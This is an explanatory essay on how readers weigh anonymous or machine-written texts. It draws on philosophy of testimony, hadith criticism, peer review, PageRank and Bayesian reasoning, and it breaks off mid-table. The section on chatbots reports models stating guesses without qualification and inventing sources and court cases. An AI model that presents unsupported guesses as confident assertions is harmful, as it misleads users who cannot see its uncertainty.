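# Judging arguments on their merits when the author is uncertain

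## How a reader decides whether to believe a text

Most of what anyone knows about medicine, history or distant places comes from texts that others wrote. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, asks what gives a reader good reason to believe such a text. In practice, readers have long relied largely on reputation, believing a doctor, a newspaper or a journal because it has a good record. Reputation helps less when a reader cannot tell who wrote something, or whether any person did. That has become common since the arrival of language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can write fluent prose on request at almost no cost.

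A reader with no medical training might come across a 3,000-word essay arguing that a widely used medicine does not work. The essay is clearly written, cites clinical trials, and moves in an orderly way from the trials to its conclusion. It carries no author's name, and nothing around it shows who published it. How much should the reader believe?

### Testimony and argument

Part of the essay is testimony, something a person tells others and asks them to believe on that person's word. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, testimony happens whenever one person tells another something. Philosophers disagree about exactly what counts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out several definitions. C. A. J. Coady's definition requires, among other things, that the speaker have the competence, authority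 or credentials to speak truly on the matter, so a reader of the unsigned essay cannot tell whether it contains testimony in his sense. Elizabeth Fricker's definition puts no limit on the speaker's relation to the subject. *Getting Told and Being Believed*, a paper on what makes testimony persuasive, holds that someone who tells another person something takes responsibility for its truth, and that the hearer believes the person and not merely the statement.

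A reader can often check whether an argument's premises support its conclusion without knowing who wrote it. Suppose the essay's central passage argues that the medicine has no useful effect because three large trials found no difference between it and a placebo, an inert pill, and trials of that size would have detected any useful effect. Anyone can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. But the reader did not run the trials and may never have seen the reports, so they take the first premise on the writer's word. Checking the second premise requires some statistics, and a reader who doesn't know any takes that on the writer's word too.

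Most texts combine arguments with claims that readers must take on trust. *The Social Epistemology of Argument*, a 1985 chapter, argues that an audience unable to judge an argument's premises must take the arguer's word for them, so the arguer's trustworthiness is relevant to a question that logic textbooks usually treat as impersonal. Scholars do the same. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) observes that most footnotes citing other work are appeals to authority, which researchers use to supply premises for their own studies.

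Philosophers have long disagreed about what a hearer needs before taking someone's word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reductionists require positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists hold that hearers may believe what people tell them unless something counts against it. Critics object that this would let a reader believe a random blogger on an arbitrary website, and the unsigned essay is close to that case. The two camps would probably agree about whether to believe the essay's main thesis, since the medicine's wide use is already some reason to doubt that it does nothing. They would disagree about small premises, such as the number of patients in a trial, which the reader has no particular reason to believe or doubt.

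A reader may believe a text because of who wrote, published or vouched for it (reputation-based trust) or because of what the reader can check in the text itself (content-based trust).

### Five methods for judging a claim

In *On Trusting Wikipedia*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus (2009) sorted the methods readers use to decide whether to believe a text into five kinds. Magnus was asking how people should read an encyclopedia whose contributors are mostly unknown, and began with the easier case of a claim on a personal website.

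**Authority** means believing a claim because a reliable source made it, so it depends wholly on knowing the source. In Magnus's example, Alice reads an account of a concert on Bob's fan site. To believe it, she must first believe that Bob attended and that he is honest. If Bob were a friend of a friend, someone could vouch for him, or he could show her his ticket stub. If she knows him only from his site, she may have nothing but his own account of himself. Institutions can have authority as well. Readers believe a report in the *New York Times* while knowing nothing about the reporter, so a missing byline does little harm when the publisher is known. The essay on the medicine has neither a byline nor a known publisher. Hardwig gives a similar example, in which a cancer researcher tells him that laetrile, a supposed remedy, does not cure cancer. He can reasonably believe this without having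 seen any of the studies because he has good reason to think the researcher is an authority. Hardwig concedes that rational deference becomes impossible where a layman cannot find out who the experts are.

**Plausibility of style** is whether the writer sounds like someone who knows the field. When Alice finds a page by George, who says he has a doctorate in physics, she considers whether he writes like a physicist. This method works without the author's name, but it relies on the fact that people who pick up a field's idiom usually pick up some of its substance. Magnus had in mind something subtler than library checklists, which cover web domains, advertising and copyright notices. Don Fallis and Martin Frické had tested such markers and found many of them poor guides to accuracy. The essay does well on style because it uses terms such as "placebo" and "effect size" correctly. Before language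 models, that would have been some reason to think a medically literate person wrote it.

**Plausibility of content** is how well a claim fits what the reader already believes, and judging it requires no knowledge of the source. Alice should reject the claim that Idaho potato farmers arranged the death of Princess Diana, even if she reads it on a site she otherwise trusts. Magnus (2009) treated this as a purely negative test, because anyone with some imagination can invent plausible falsehoods. A claim that the medicine had killed half its users would fail. A claim that it works no better than a placebo is surprising but possible, so the essay passes, but passing adds little reason to believe it.

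**Calibration** means checking the parts of a text one already knows about and extending the result to the rest. If George is right about the physics Alice has studied, she has some reason to believe him about the physics she has not. The reader doesn't need to know who the source is here either, but does need to know something about the subject, and the points the reader can check must be a fair sample of the whole. Magnus illustrates the weakness with an evil twin who knows exactly what you know and tries to deceive you by telling the truth on every point you can check and lying on all the others. Calibration can also fail without a deceiver. A reader of the essay who has taken the medicine may know its usual dose and common side effects, and may find both reported correctly. But anyone could have copied those from the leaflet in the box, and they have no bearing on whether the trial results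 are right.

**Sampling** means comparing several sources and giving more credit to what most of them agree on. A second medical opinion is an everyday example. The second doctor will probably catch a careless mistake by the first, but will repeat an error caused by a faulty test they both rely on. The reader of the essay can search for other accounts of the medicine without learning who wrote this one, but must know whether those accounts are independent of it and of each other, because ten pages that all repeat one review of the trials amount to one source.

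Of the five, only authority fails completely when the author's name is missing. Sampling usually leads the reader back to reputation, because a reader who finds that the sources conflict has to choose among them on some other ground.

### What changes when a chatbot wrote the text

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) applied the methods from the Wikipedia paper to chatbots, programs that answer users' questions with text from a language model, and found that they mostly worked badly. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority because it models discourse but not the world that discourse describes, so it has no concern for truth. Judging by style fails because the training that makes a model's text resemble expert writing breaks the link between fluency and knowledge. Checking whether the content is plausible still helps readers reject absurd claims. By 2025 Magnus had also accepted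 a positive use for plausibility: when a person sincerely asserts something plausible and little is at stake, that may be enough to believe it. Chatbot text does not qualify, because nothing in it reliably separates an assertion from a guess. Magnus thinks sampling, by asking several chatbots or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once.

Later work supports the worry about guesses and assertions. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that has only 60 per cent confidence in its answer about the steam engine but still names Thomas Newcomen and the year 1712 without qualification. Engineers can adjust a model so that its internal confidence matches how often it is right, which they call "calibration" (unrelated to Magnus's method), but the reader never sees the internal figure. People don't reliably allow for this hidden uncertainty, and they treat a chatbot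 as an authority whether or not it can be one. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), the more convincing a chatbot's prose was, the more uncritically evaluators accepted its content. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) adds that an apparent explanation can win trust even when it is random and unrelated to the answer.

Calibration, which means judging a source by checking the claims one already knows about, works better with people than with chatbots. People learn subjects in connected stretches, so someone who is competent on one point is likely to be competent on the neighbouring point, and it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. Magnus tested ChatGPT on two neighbouring points. The first was the argument from inductive risk, a much-discussed idea in the philosophy of science about weighing the consequences of error before accepting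 a hypothesis. The second was the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a closely related idea whose abbreviated label appears in only a handful of papers. When asked about the thesis with no lead-in, ChatGPT replied that it had no information. When asked about inductive risk first, it described that quite well, then produced several paragraphs about the thesis, often terrible ones. One answer named the thesis's originators as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although the second and third names in the label are Rudner and Douglas. The good answer on the first topic was no evidence of competence on the second, and raising the first topic had prompted the bad answer. Readers' checks also tend to fall where a model is strongest, because what lay readers already know tends to be what many people have written about, and that is where the model has had the most to learn from.

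Wikipedia had posed a milder version of the problem. Readers who know about as much about black holes as Alice does have already corrected the points in the entry that she can check, so her checks will come out well whether or not the rest is accurate.

Two of Magnus's examples come from ChatGPT 3.5. He notes that the James-Rudner-Douglas example worked from that model's release through the end of 2023. In the other, lawyers filed invented court decisions after ChatGPT assured them that it had found the cases in legal databases, which it had no way to consult. Current chatbots can search the web and open the documents they cite, so that limitation no longer holds in general. The claim that a model has no picture of the world is also in dispute. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on records of the board game Othello and found strong evidence that it had built an internal representation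 of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot trained on everything would hold such a representation only inside its larger model of discourse, where other talk about Othello, or about Shakespeare's play, could interfere with it. He thus accepts that internal models can form but leaves open how good they get, which has to be measured. He is also cautious about belief, saying that chatbots have none "in the usual sense" and leaving the nature of belief unresolved.

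The argument about calibration assumes only that a source's reliability varies sharply from topic to topic in ways a reader cannot predict, so it does not depend on any of these claims. Reliability could vary this way in a model that is far better than ChatGPT 3.5 on average, or in an essay that several people, or a person and a program, put together from parts of different quality.

### Putting numbers on evidence

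Each method supplies evidence, and evidence comes in different strengths. Three terms make the strength exact. The prior is how probable a reader thinks a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is how probable the reader should think it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Expressed as odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

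posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Magnus's Wikipedia paper gives an example in which nine in ten claims that people add to an encyclopedia are false. Suppose also that intuition about what sounds plausible is very good, passing every true claim and only 5 per cent of false ones. Of 1,000 claims, all 100 true ones pass, and so do 45 of the 900 false ones. Nearly one in three of the 145 claims that pass are therefore false. In terms of odds, the prior odds that a claim is true are 1 to 9, and the likelihood ratio is 100 per cent divided by 5 per cent, or 20. The posterior odds are therefore 20 to 9, a probability of about 69 per cent. If half the claims had been true, a reader could be about 95 per cent sure of a claim that passed the same test.

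If editors have already deleted every claim that sounds implausible, the remaining claims all sound plausible, including the false ones. A reader who applies the same test again gets a likelihood ratio of 1 and learns nothing from it. Whoever wrote the essay on the medicine may well have cut any sentence that would have struck a reader as odd.

The prior matters a good deal for that essay. A reader who starts with a 5 per cent probability, or odds of 1 to 19, that a medicine in such wide use does nothing would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 just to reach even odds. Several pieces of evidence can reach that ratio together, because the ratios of independent pieces multiply, but a second web page that copies the essay is not independent and adds nothing.

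Readers who accept all this arithmetic can still disagree about what to do with the essay. Some would judge the text alone. Others treat the author as evidence and would want to know who wrote the text before reading far. Still others think a text needs someone behind it. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues for this view on the ground that readers care above all about the thinking that produced the words. Some advise ignoring arguments the reader cannot check, however good they look. The disagreement comes down to four questions: whether good writing is still evidence about the writer, how well readers judge a text without knowing its source, whether they can identify the author from the text anyway, and how much they can check without trusting the author.

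## How readers came to rely on names

People judged texts by their sources long before printing. In most of the systems that grew out of this habit, a few readers checked what a text said, and everyone who lacked the time or skill to check relied on the name of an author, teacher or publisher as a sign of what those readers had found. This saved a great deal of work, but it also gave people a reason to forge names and led readers to pass over good texts that had no name on them.

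### Graded transmitters in early Islam

One of the most thorough of these systems developed in Islamic scholarship between the eighth and tenth centuries. A hadith is a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said or did, and scholars expected each one to come with an isnad, a list of the people who had passed it on. One isnad runs from a teacher named Muhammad ibn Yusuf back through four other men to Abu Hurayra, who knew the Prophet.

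In *Authenticating Hadith and the History of Hadith Criticism*, Brown (2021) traces the demand for chains of transmission to forgery. In the civil war between Ali, the fourth caliph, and Muawiya, the governor of Syria, Ali's supporters circulated a saying in which the Prophet told Muslims to kill Muawiya if he ever climbed the Prophet's pulpit. Muawiya's side responded by forging sayings that praised him. The scholar Ibn Sirin (d. 729) recalled that nobody asked about chains until civil war broke out, when people began to say "Name for us your sources". They wanted to accept reports from the orthodox and ignore reports from heretics.

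A forger could invent a chain as easily as a saying, so critics began to grade the people in the chains. They could not grade someone they could not identify, and by the middle of the ninth century they dismissed a transmitter as "unknown" unless two well-known people had narrated from him. For everyone else, critics collected all the reports the person had passed on and checked whether the same teachers' other students had passed them on too. They considered a transmitter accurate if his reports regularly matched those of his fellow students, but not if he often quoted famous teachers saying things that none of their other students recognised. In the early tenth century Ibn Abi Hatim al-Razi listed eight grades. Jurists could use the reports of a "reliable" transmitter as proof and those of a "weak" one only to support other evidence, and they were not to use those of a "liar" at all.

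The grades depended much more on a person's record than on his character. Critics kept accepting the hadiths of Ismail ibn Ulayya even though he once got so drunk that others had to take him home on a donkey. Al-Bukhari, the most revered of the critics, took two reports from an extreme member of the Kharijites, a sect that Sunnis considered heretical. Piety was a poor guide to reliability. Ghulam Khalil was so beloved as a saint that Baghdad's markets closed the day he died, but when someone questioned his hadiths, he admitted forging them to improve people's hearts. A grade was a kind of meta-evidence, or evidence about the quality of other evidence. It rested on a comparison that anyone with the same reports could in principle repeat.

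Relying on chains of transmission gave people a reason to forge them. Brown thinks forging chains was arguably more common than forging the sayings themselves. In a debate, Amr ibn Ubayd wanted to cite a hadith that his opponents already accepted as authentic. He had no chain of his own for it, so he invented one through his teacher. A man named Maysara forged a notebook of hadiths in praise of human reason, and three other people then gave it new chains. A careful reader looking for corroboration would have found four sets of chains leading to four different scholars, all for the work of one forger. Some modern historians are more sceptical. Joseph Schacht argued in 1950 that chains "grew backwards", because people extended them to earlier and more prestigious figures as standards rose, so an especially perfect chain was a sign of late invention.

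Early hadith critics sometimes judged a report by its text, the matn, as well as by its chain of transmitters. Brown (2008), in *How We Know Early Ḥadīth Critics Did Matn Criticism*, gives fifteen examples from the ninth and tenth centuries. They disprove the strong version of a long-held Western view that the critics looked only at chains. Ignaz Goldziher, who founded this line of research, wrote that Muslim critics had no feeling for even crude anachronisms if the chain was sound. In one of Brown's examples, al-Bukhari records an objection to a hadith in which the Prophet forbids people to break Muslim coins, on the grounds that a governor born after the Prophet's death minted the first such coins. In another, al-Bukhari rejects a prediction that the signs of the Day of Judgment would come after the year 200 of the Islamic calendar, because that year had passed without them. The critic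 Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj noticed that a man who equated one chapter of the Qur'an with a quarter of the whole book had said the same of four other chapters, which adds up to more than the whole.

Brown argues that critics rarely rejected a hadith openly for its content because they were in a bitter dispute with rationalist theologians, who held that only the meaning of a report could show whether it was authentic and who mocked scholars of chains as fools. A critic who called a hadith's content absurd would have conceded the rationalists' point, so he blamed a transmitter instead. Brown took a random sample of 100 hadiths from the earliest surviving book of forgeries, written around 1100, and found that 95 had already appeared in older books that listed unreliable transmitters with examples of their reports. For the first book of forgeries that relied on content alone, written in the fourteenth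 century, the figure was 62 per cent of a sample of 50. Brown acknowledges that the inference is indirect, since it assumes that scholars centuries apart found the same things unacceptable, but individual cases fit it well. For example, a ninth-century critic called the hadith "Whoever says something and then sneezes, what he says is true" a lie without giving a reason, and five centuries later Ibn al-Qayyim rejected it on the grounds that people have often lied while sneezing.

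If Brown is right, a low grade was often a judgment about content recorded as a judgment about a person, and a jurist who looked up the grade relied on the judgment about content without seeing it. This probably served most jurists well, but it hid the critic's reasons from anyone who might have disputed them, and some were open to dispute. Ibn Hibban, for example, declared a hadith about a gold tooth a forgery because the Prophet had forbidden men to wear gold, but two later authorities replied that men may use gold for prosthetics. The coin hadith, meanwhile, stayed in several respected collections.

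### Famous names and a forged decree

Scholars in medieval Europe also relied on names, but had nothing like the hadith critics' grading. They called a writer whose words carried authority, usually one long dead, an *auctor*, and settled questions partly by quoting such writers. Alastair Minnis, in *Medieval Theory of Authorship* (1984), found that medieval scholars gave works of unknown authorship far less weight than works under a famous name. In the twelfth century, the English courtier Walter Map put ancient-sounding names on a tract against marriage because he expected readers to reject it under his own, and it became very popular. When he later claimed it, some people did not believe him, and he complained that his only offence was being alive.

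Wrong names could last a long time in this system. In 1255 the arts faculty at Paris put the *Book of Causes* on its syllabus as a work of Aristotle. Thomas Aquinas discovered the mistake around 1272, when he compared the book with a new Latin translation of the *Elements of Theology* by Proclus, who lived long after Aristotle, and saw that it drew on Proclus's work. Medieval scholars also knew that authorities could conflict. In the twelfth century Peter Abelard arranged contradictory quotations from the Church Fathers under 158 questions, and Alan of Lille remarked that authority has a nose of wax, which people can bend in either direction.

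The Donation of Constantine is a famous forgery in which the emperor Constantine, who ruled in the early fourth century, appears to give the pope authority over Rome and the western half of the empire. It probably dates from the eighth century, and supporters of the papacy cited it for hundreds of years, especially in the thirteenth century, when popes were pressing their claims to political power. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla showed from the text that Constantine could not have written it.

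Valla argued partly from language. The writer of the decree had Constantine consult his "satraps", but satraps were Persian governors, and no Roman emperor's council included any. Much of the Latin was also clumsy in ways that Valla, an expert on classical usage, could date to a later and less educated period. The decree also placed the pope above the patriarch of Constantinople at a time when, by its own account, Constantine had not yet founded the city. Valla added that if the gift had really happened, there should have been coins in the pope's name, and historians of the period should have noticed half the empire changing hands, but none of them mentioned it.

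Valla had an obvious motive for attacking the Donation, since his employer, King Alfonso of Aragon, was at war with the pope's allies over Naples. A reader who judged the treatise by its author would have had good reason to distrust it, but anyone with enough Latin and history could confirm the anachronisms. Few people knew that much, though, and most of those who eventually stopped believing the Donation was genuine did so because scholars they trusted had rejected it. In 1681 the French monk Jean Mabillon published a systematic method for dating charters by their script, formulas and seals. It made content checks on old documents much better, but also more clearly a job for specialists.

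### The word of a gentleman

The Royal Society, founded in London in 1660, took as its motto *Nullius in verba*, roughly "on nobody's word". Members were supposed to trust experiments rather than ancient authorities, but in practice most of them could not repeat most experiments. Robert Boyle used an expensive, leaky air pump to study the effects of removing air from a glass vessel. Only a handful of these pumps existed in Europe in the 1660s, so nearly everyone who accepted Boyle's results relied on his report of them.

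In *A Social History of Truth* (1994), the historian Steven Shapin argues that the experimenters borrowed the rules of polite society. A gentleman had an independent income, so nobody could easily pay or pressure him to lie, and his honour depended on his word, so calling him a liar was a serious insult. Servants, tradesmen and most women depended on others, and people assumed that this made them less truthful. Boyle's assistants built the apparatus and often performed and recorded the experiments, but he rarely named them, and the results drew their credibility from him. When critics pointed out that divers did not feel water pressing on them, Boyle replied that the effects of pressure on lifeless objects should count for more than the accounts of "ignorant divers". The water could press on divers without their feeling it, because it presses evenly from all sides.

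Other historians think Shapin gives too much weight to rank. In *A Culture of Fact* (2000), Barbara Shapiro traced the experimenters' habits to the English law courts. Jurors there already considered a witness's social standing, but they also weighed skill, opportunity to observe, impartiality and agreement with other witnesses. On either account the motto was misleading, because the Society's members had stopped deferring to Aristotle but still relied on one another's word for nearly everything they had not seen.

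### Foucault's exchange

The French philosopher Michel Foucault put forward a broader theory in a 1969 lecture, "What Is an Author?" He held that an author is more than a text's writer: it is a role that only some texts have, and it affects how people use them. *Writing with machines?* (2025), an article on student essays and chatbots, repeats his examples: a private letter has a signer and a poster on a wall has a writer, but neither has an author in this sense.

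Foucault claimed that medieval readers accepted stories, epics and plays without asking who wrote them, but accepted a statement about medicine or the stars as true only if it came with a name such as Hippocrates or Pliny. In the seventeenth or eighteenth century, he said, this reversed. Readers began to accept scientific statements because they belonged to a body of truths that anyone could demonstrate again, and a discoverer's name served mainly to label a theorem or an effect. Readers now expected literary works to have an author, and wanted to know who had written an anonymous poem, when and why.

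Historians have objected to both halves of Foucault's account. Roger Chartier argued in "Foucault's Chiasmus" (2003) that names did not fade from science in this period, since experimenters relied on the standing of their witnesses, much as Shapin describes. He also pointed out that scribes were already compiling manuscripts of single literary authors' works in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. James Raven's counts of British fiction are also a problem for Foucault's account, because roughly four in five new novels between 1750 and 1790 appeared without the author's name on the title page. A more modest claim is still defensible, that readers have wanted names for different reasons in different kinds of writing. Readers of a poem usually want the name to help them interpret it, while readers of a medical claim want it to help them decide whether to believe it.

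### Print without names

Governments wanted authors named so that they could hold someone responsible for what was printed. In 1642 the English Parliament ordered printers to publish nothing without the author's name and consent, and warned that it would proceed against a printer who disobeyed as if he had written the work himself. Foucault thought modern authorship began in much this way, with books coming to have authors when authorities wanted someone to punish. Writers with something dangerous to say therefore had good reason to publish anonymously.

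In 1702 an unsigned pamphlet called *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters* urged the English government to crush the Protestants who worshipped outside the Church of England. Some churchmen approved. Then it came out that the author was Daniel Defoe, himself a Dissenter, who had meant it as a parody. The government put him in the pillory. Those churchmen had found no sign of a joke in the text, and once they knew who wrote it, they took the same words to mean the opposite.

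Pseudonyms worked better in political argument, where writers on both sides could lay out reasons for readers to weigh. In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 85 essays in favour of the proposed United States constitution under the name "Publius". Scholars later used small habits of wording to work out who had written the disputed ones. In the first essay Hamilton declined to discuss his motives and added, "My arguments will be open to all, and may be judged of by all." Opponents of the constitution wrote as "Brutus" and "Cato". Some people thought pseudonyms were unfair, and the printer of a Boston newspaper that favoured the constitution announced that he would publish essays on it only if the writers left their names with him, to hand over to anyone who asked. Critics replied that the policy would frighten people off and that it made no difference to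 an argument who had written it. Pseudonyms could still build up reputations, though, because names like "Publius" appeared repeatedly in the same newspapers for months.

A false name could also protect a text from readers' prejudice. Charlotte, Emily and Anne Brontë published their poems in 1846 as Currer, Ellis and Acton Bell, and Charlotte later explained that they had suspected critics of judging women's writing unfairly. Readers who rely on names can let such prejudice affect their judgment. The hadith critics partly avoided this by grading people mainly on how well their past reports held up.

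Reviewers in the leading British periodicals of the early nineteenth century, including the *Edinburgh Review*, did not sign their work. Readers relied on the name of the periodical, which they trusted or distrusted, instead of the author's. The editor knew the writers and answered for them. Much the same shift from author to publisher later happened in science, where it took far longer.

### Referees and journals

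Henry Oldenburg, the Royal Society's secretary, started the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665 and chose its contents largely himself. When the Society took over the journal in 1752, it set up a committee to select papers, but printed a notice saying that the committee did not answer for the facts or the reasoning in them, which still rested on "the credit or judgment of their respective authors". Publication meant that the committee found a paper interesting, but did not yet mean that anyone had checked it.

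The Society began collecting regular written reports from expert referees in the 1830s, and for the next century journals used referees unevenly, often at the editor's whim. In 1936 Albert Einstein, the most famous physicist of the time, and Nathan Rosen sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that gravitational waves do not exist. The editor sent it to a referee, who wrote ten pages of objections. Einstein replied angrily that he had not authorised anyone to show the paper to specialists before it was printed, and he withdrew it. The referee, whose name Einstein did not know, was right. He was the physicist Howard Percy Robertson, and he had seen from the text that the apparent proof rested on a poor choice of coordinates. He later explained the error in person to Einstein's assistant, and by the time the paper appeared in another journal, its conclusion had changed.

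Refereeing became standard only in the decades after the Second World War, when the number of papers grew quickly and governments began to spend heavily on research. *Nature* published the structure of DNA in 1953 without sending the paper to referees, and did not require refereeing for every paper until 1973. Once most journals used referees, readers could infer from a journal's title that two or three specialists had probably read a paper closely. Some journals also hide the author's name so that referees will judge only the content, and researchers have run many experiments on whether this changes the verdicts.

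In 1975 the information scientist Eugene Garfield's company began publishing an annual impact factor for each journal, which is the number of citations in one year to the journal's articles from the previous two years, divided by the number of those articles. Universities began to use it in hiring instead of reading the candidates' papers. Per Seglen showed in 1992 that the figure is a poor guide to any one article, because about 15 per cent of a typical journal's articles receive half of its citations.

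Peer review also checks less than many readers assume. Referees normally see the manuscript, not the patients, samples or raw records. In 1998 the *Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a study of twelve children that suggested a link between a common vaccine and autism. Years later the journalist Brian Deer compared the paper with the children's medical histories and found that they did not match. The journal retracted the paper in 2010. Until then, readers who believed the study because it appeared in the *Lancet* were relying on referees who could not have found the mismatch from the manuscript.

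### Scoring pages by their links

The web removed most of the intermediaries between writers and readers. Anyone could publish, there were no global norms to assure quality (*Social web and Wikipedia*, 2025), and there were far too many pages for editors to grade. *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) described a prototype called Google that covered at least 24 million pages and made heavy use of the links between them. Google's ranking method, PageRank, treats a link much as Garfield treated a citation, but gives more weight to links from pages with high scores.

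A page's score is a small fixed amount plus a share of the score of every page that links to it. Each page divides its own score equally among the pages it links to. With the usual settings, and N pages in all,

score of a page = 0.15 ÷ N + 0.85 × (for each page linking to it, that page's score ÷ the number of links on it, added up)

Each score depends on other scores, so the computer gives every page the same score to start, then applies the formula to all of them repeatedly until the scores stop changing. Suppose the web has three pages. Page A links to B and C, page B links to C, and page C links to A. The scores settle at about 0.39 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.40 for C. Pages A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores almost twice as high because C has a high score and links only to A, while A divides its contribution between B and C.

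*The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) compares the method to an idealised surfer who clicks on links at random. In the version above, the surfer follows a link 85 per cent of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page on the web, and a page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there. The paper presents this as a way to rate pages "objectively and mechanically" and to measure human interest and attention. Attention is some evidence of quality if people tend to link to pages they have read and found good, but the method does not check whether a page is right.

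As with the chains, people had reason to fake the scores. Website owners bought links and built "link farms", groups of pages that existed only to link to one another, and search companies have fought both practices ever since. Honest links could also mislead, since people link to gossip because it is entertaining.

### An encyclopedia without authors

Wikipedia, which began in 2001, lets almost anyone edit its articles, and by 2006 it was one of the most popular reference works in the world. Critics worried that nobody knew who had written it. In 2005 an anonymous contributor had changed the biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler to suggest that he might have had a part in the Kennedy assassinations, and the claim stayed up for about four months. In his essay "Digital Maoism" (2006), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier complained that removing the people from a text made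 it sound like an oracle, with no personality or context by which to judge it. The same year Larry Sanger, who had helped found Wikipedia, announced a rival called Citizendium, which required contributors to use their real names and gave experts the final say, but it attracted few contributors.

Wikipedia took the other course. Its rules set the threshold for including a statement as "verifiability, not truth". Editors had to cite a reliable published source for any disputed claim they added, and even experts could not add original research. A public history recorded every change. Under these rules, an editor's identity should not matter. In early 2007, a prominent editor who had told the *New Yorker* that he was a professor of theology turned out to be a 24-year-old without a doctorate. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's other founder, suggested checking the credentials of editors who claimed them,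 but the community did not adopt the idea.

Under Wikipedia's sourcing rules, readers rely on the names of the journals, publishers and newspapers in the footnotes rather than the name of the editor, which is why Wikipedia's editors spend so much effort arguing over which sources are reliable. Any reader can in principle follow the footnotes, but very few do. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found in 2020 that readers clicked on a reference about once in every 300 page views. The rest of the time, they relied on Wikipedia's general reputation and assumed that somebody else had checked.

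### Scoring sites by their facts

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) tried to judge sources across the web without using links, scoring websites by how many of their facts were correct. Sixteen programs extracted simple statements from web pages in a fixed form, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". Deciding which statements were true was circular, because a page is accurate if its facts are correct, but the best sign that a fact is correct is that accurate pages state it.

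They broke the circle by repetition, much as PageRank does. The method can begin by assuming that every page is right 80 per cent of the time. It then estimates how probable each fact is, resets each page's accuracy to the average probability of its facts, and repeats both steps until the figures settle. In one of the paper's examples, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan. If there are ten possible wrong answers, and a mistaken page is equally likely to give any of them, a page that is right 80 per cent of the time is 40 times as likely to state a nationality if it is true as if it is false (0.8 against 0.02). Two of the American pages cancel the two Kenyan ones, and the other two make the odds 40 × 40, or 1,600 to 1, in favour of American. The method then lowers its estimate of the Kenyan pages' accuracy and gives less weight to whatever else they state.

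Most of the errors came from the extraction programs, not the pages. In the same example, five programs of varying quality read eight pages and extracted "USA" twelve times and "Kenya" twelve times, some of these from pages that did not mention Obama's nationality. A simple count would have produced a tie. The researchers therefore estimated the reliability of each program as well as the accuracy of each page, so that a bad program's errors would not lower an accurate page's score.

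The researchers applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted statements and obtained scores for about 119 million pages. The scores had almost no relation to PageRank, which ranks pages by the links to them. Of fifteen popular gossip sites, fourteen were in the top 15 per cent of websites by PageRank, but all fifteen were in the bottom half for factual accuracy. The researchers also checked by hand 100 random sites with very high accuracy scores and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

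The method judged pages by their content, without using the author's or publisher's name. It could check facts such as a birthplace or a date but could not assess an argument. It also treated pages as independent, although Dong and colleagues note that some sites copy from others and that nobody had yet managed to detect copying across billions of sources. Google said at the time that it had no specific plans to use the method in its products.

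The method also worked much better when the researchers set the initial accuracies by comparing pages with Freebase, a large public database of facts, instead of giving every page the same 80 per cent. Its score for ranking true statements above false ones rose from 0.44 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. Freebase had taken much of its content from Wikipedia.

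## The case for judging the text alone

An author's name lets readers rely on checks that other people have made, but readers who can check the argument themselves may no longer need the name. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, gave the best-known version of this position in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), part of his long series of blog posts on how to weigh evidence.

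### Barry, Charles, David and Ernie

In the essay, a listener named Arthur judges statements by four people. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, each make a surprising statement about rocks without giving reasons. Arthur thinks Barry's statement is 90 per cent likely to be true and Charles's 10 per cent. David and Ernie each make a surprising statement about physics, and both say they have given the best explanation they can. David supports his with a detailed argument and references, while Ernie's argument depends on several leaps of faith. Arthur thinks David's statement is 90 per cent likely to be true and Ernie's 10 per cent.

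So far authority and argument seem to be equally strong evidence. Arthur then asks all four for whatever they left out. Barry and Charles give equally good technical cases, with accurate references. David and Ernie have about the same credentials; perhaps both are physicists or both are clowns. Yudkowsky argues that Barry should now have at most a small advantage over Charles, but that David should keep a great advantage over Ernie. Hearing the arguments removes almost all of the advantage that came from authority, but learning the credentials doesn't reduce the advantage of a better argument.

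He explains this with a garden sprinkler. Suppose the sprinkler runs for 10 per cent of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90 per cent of the time the sprinkler is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9 per cent. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 per cent, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler. Knowing about the sprinkler "screens off" the night. In general, one fact screens off a second when someone who already knows the first can learn nothing more about a third from the second.

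For arguments and experts, Yudkowsky draws this graph, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

Truth → Argument → Expert belief

If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who come across them tend to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that a good argument exists, which is in turn a sign that the claim is true. A reader who already has the argument doesn't need a sign of it. In symbols, where P(truth | argument) means the probability that the claim is true given that there is a good argument for it,

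P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

### The same result in numbers

Imagine 1,000 claims, of which 500 are true. A good argument exists for 80 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones. An expert believes 90 per cent of the claims that have a good argument and 20 per cent of those without one.

| What the reader knows | True claims | False claims | Probability of truth |
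|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| The expert believes the claim | 380 | 135 | about 74% |
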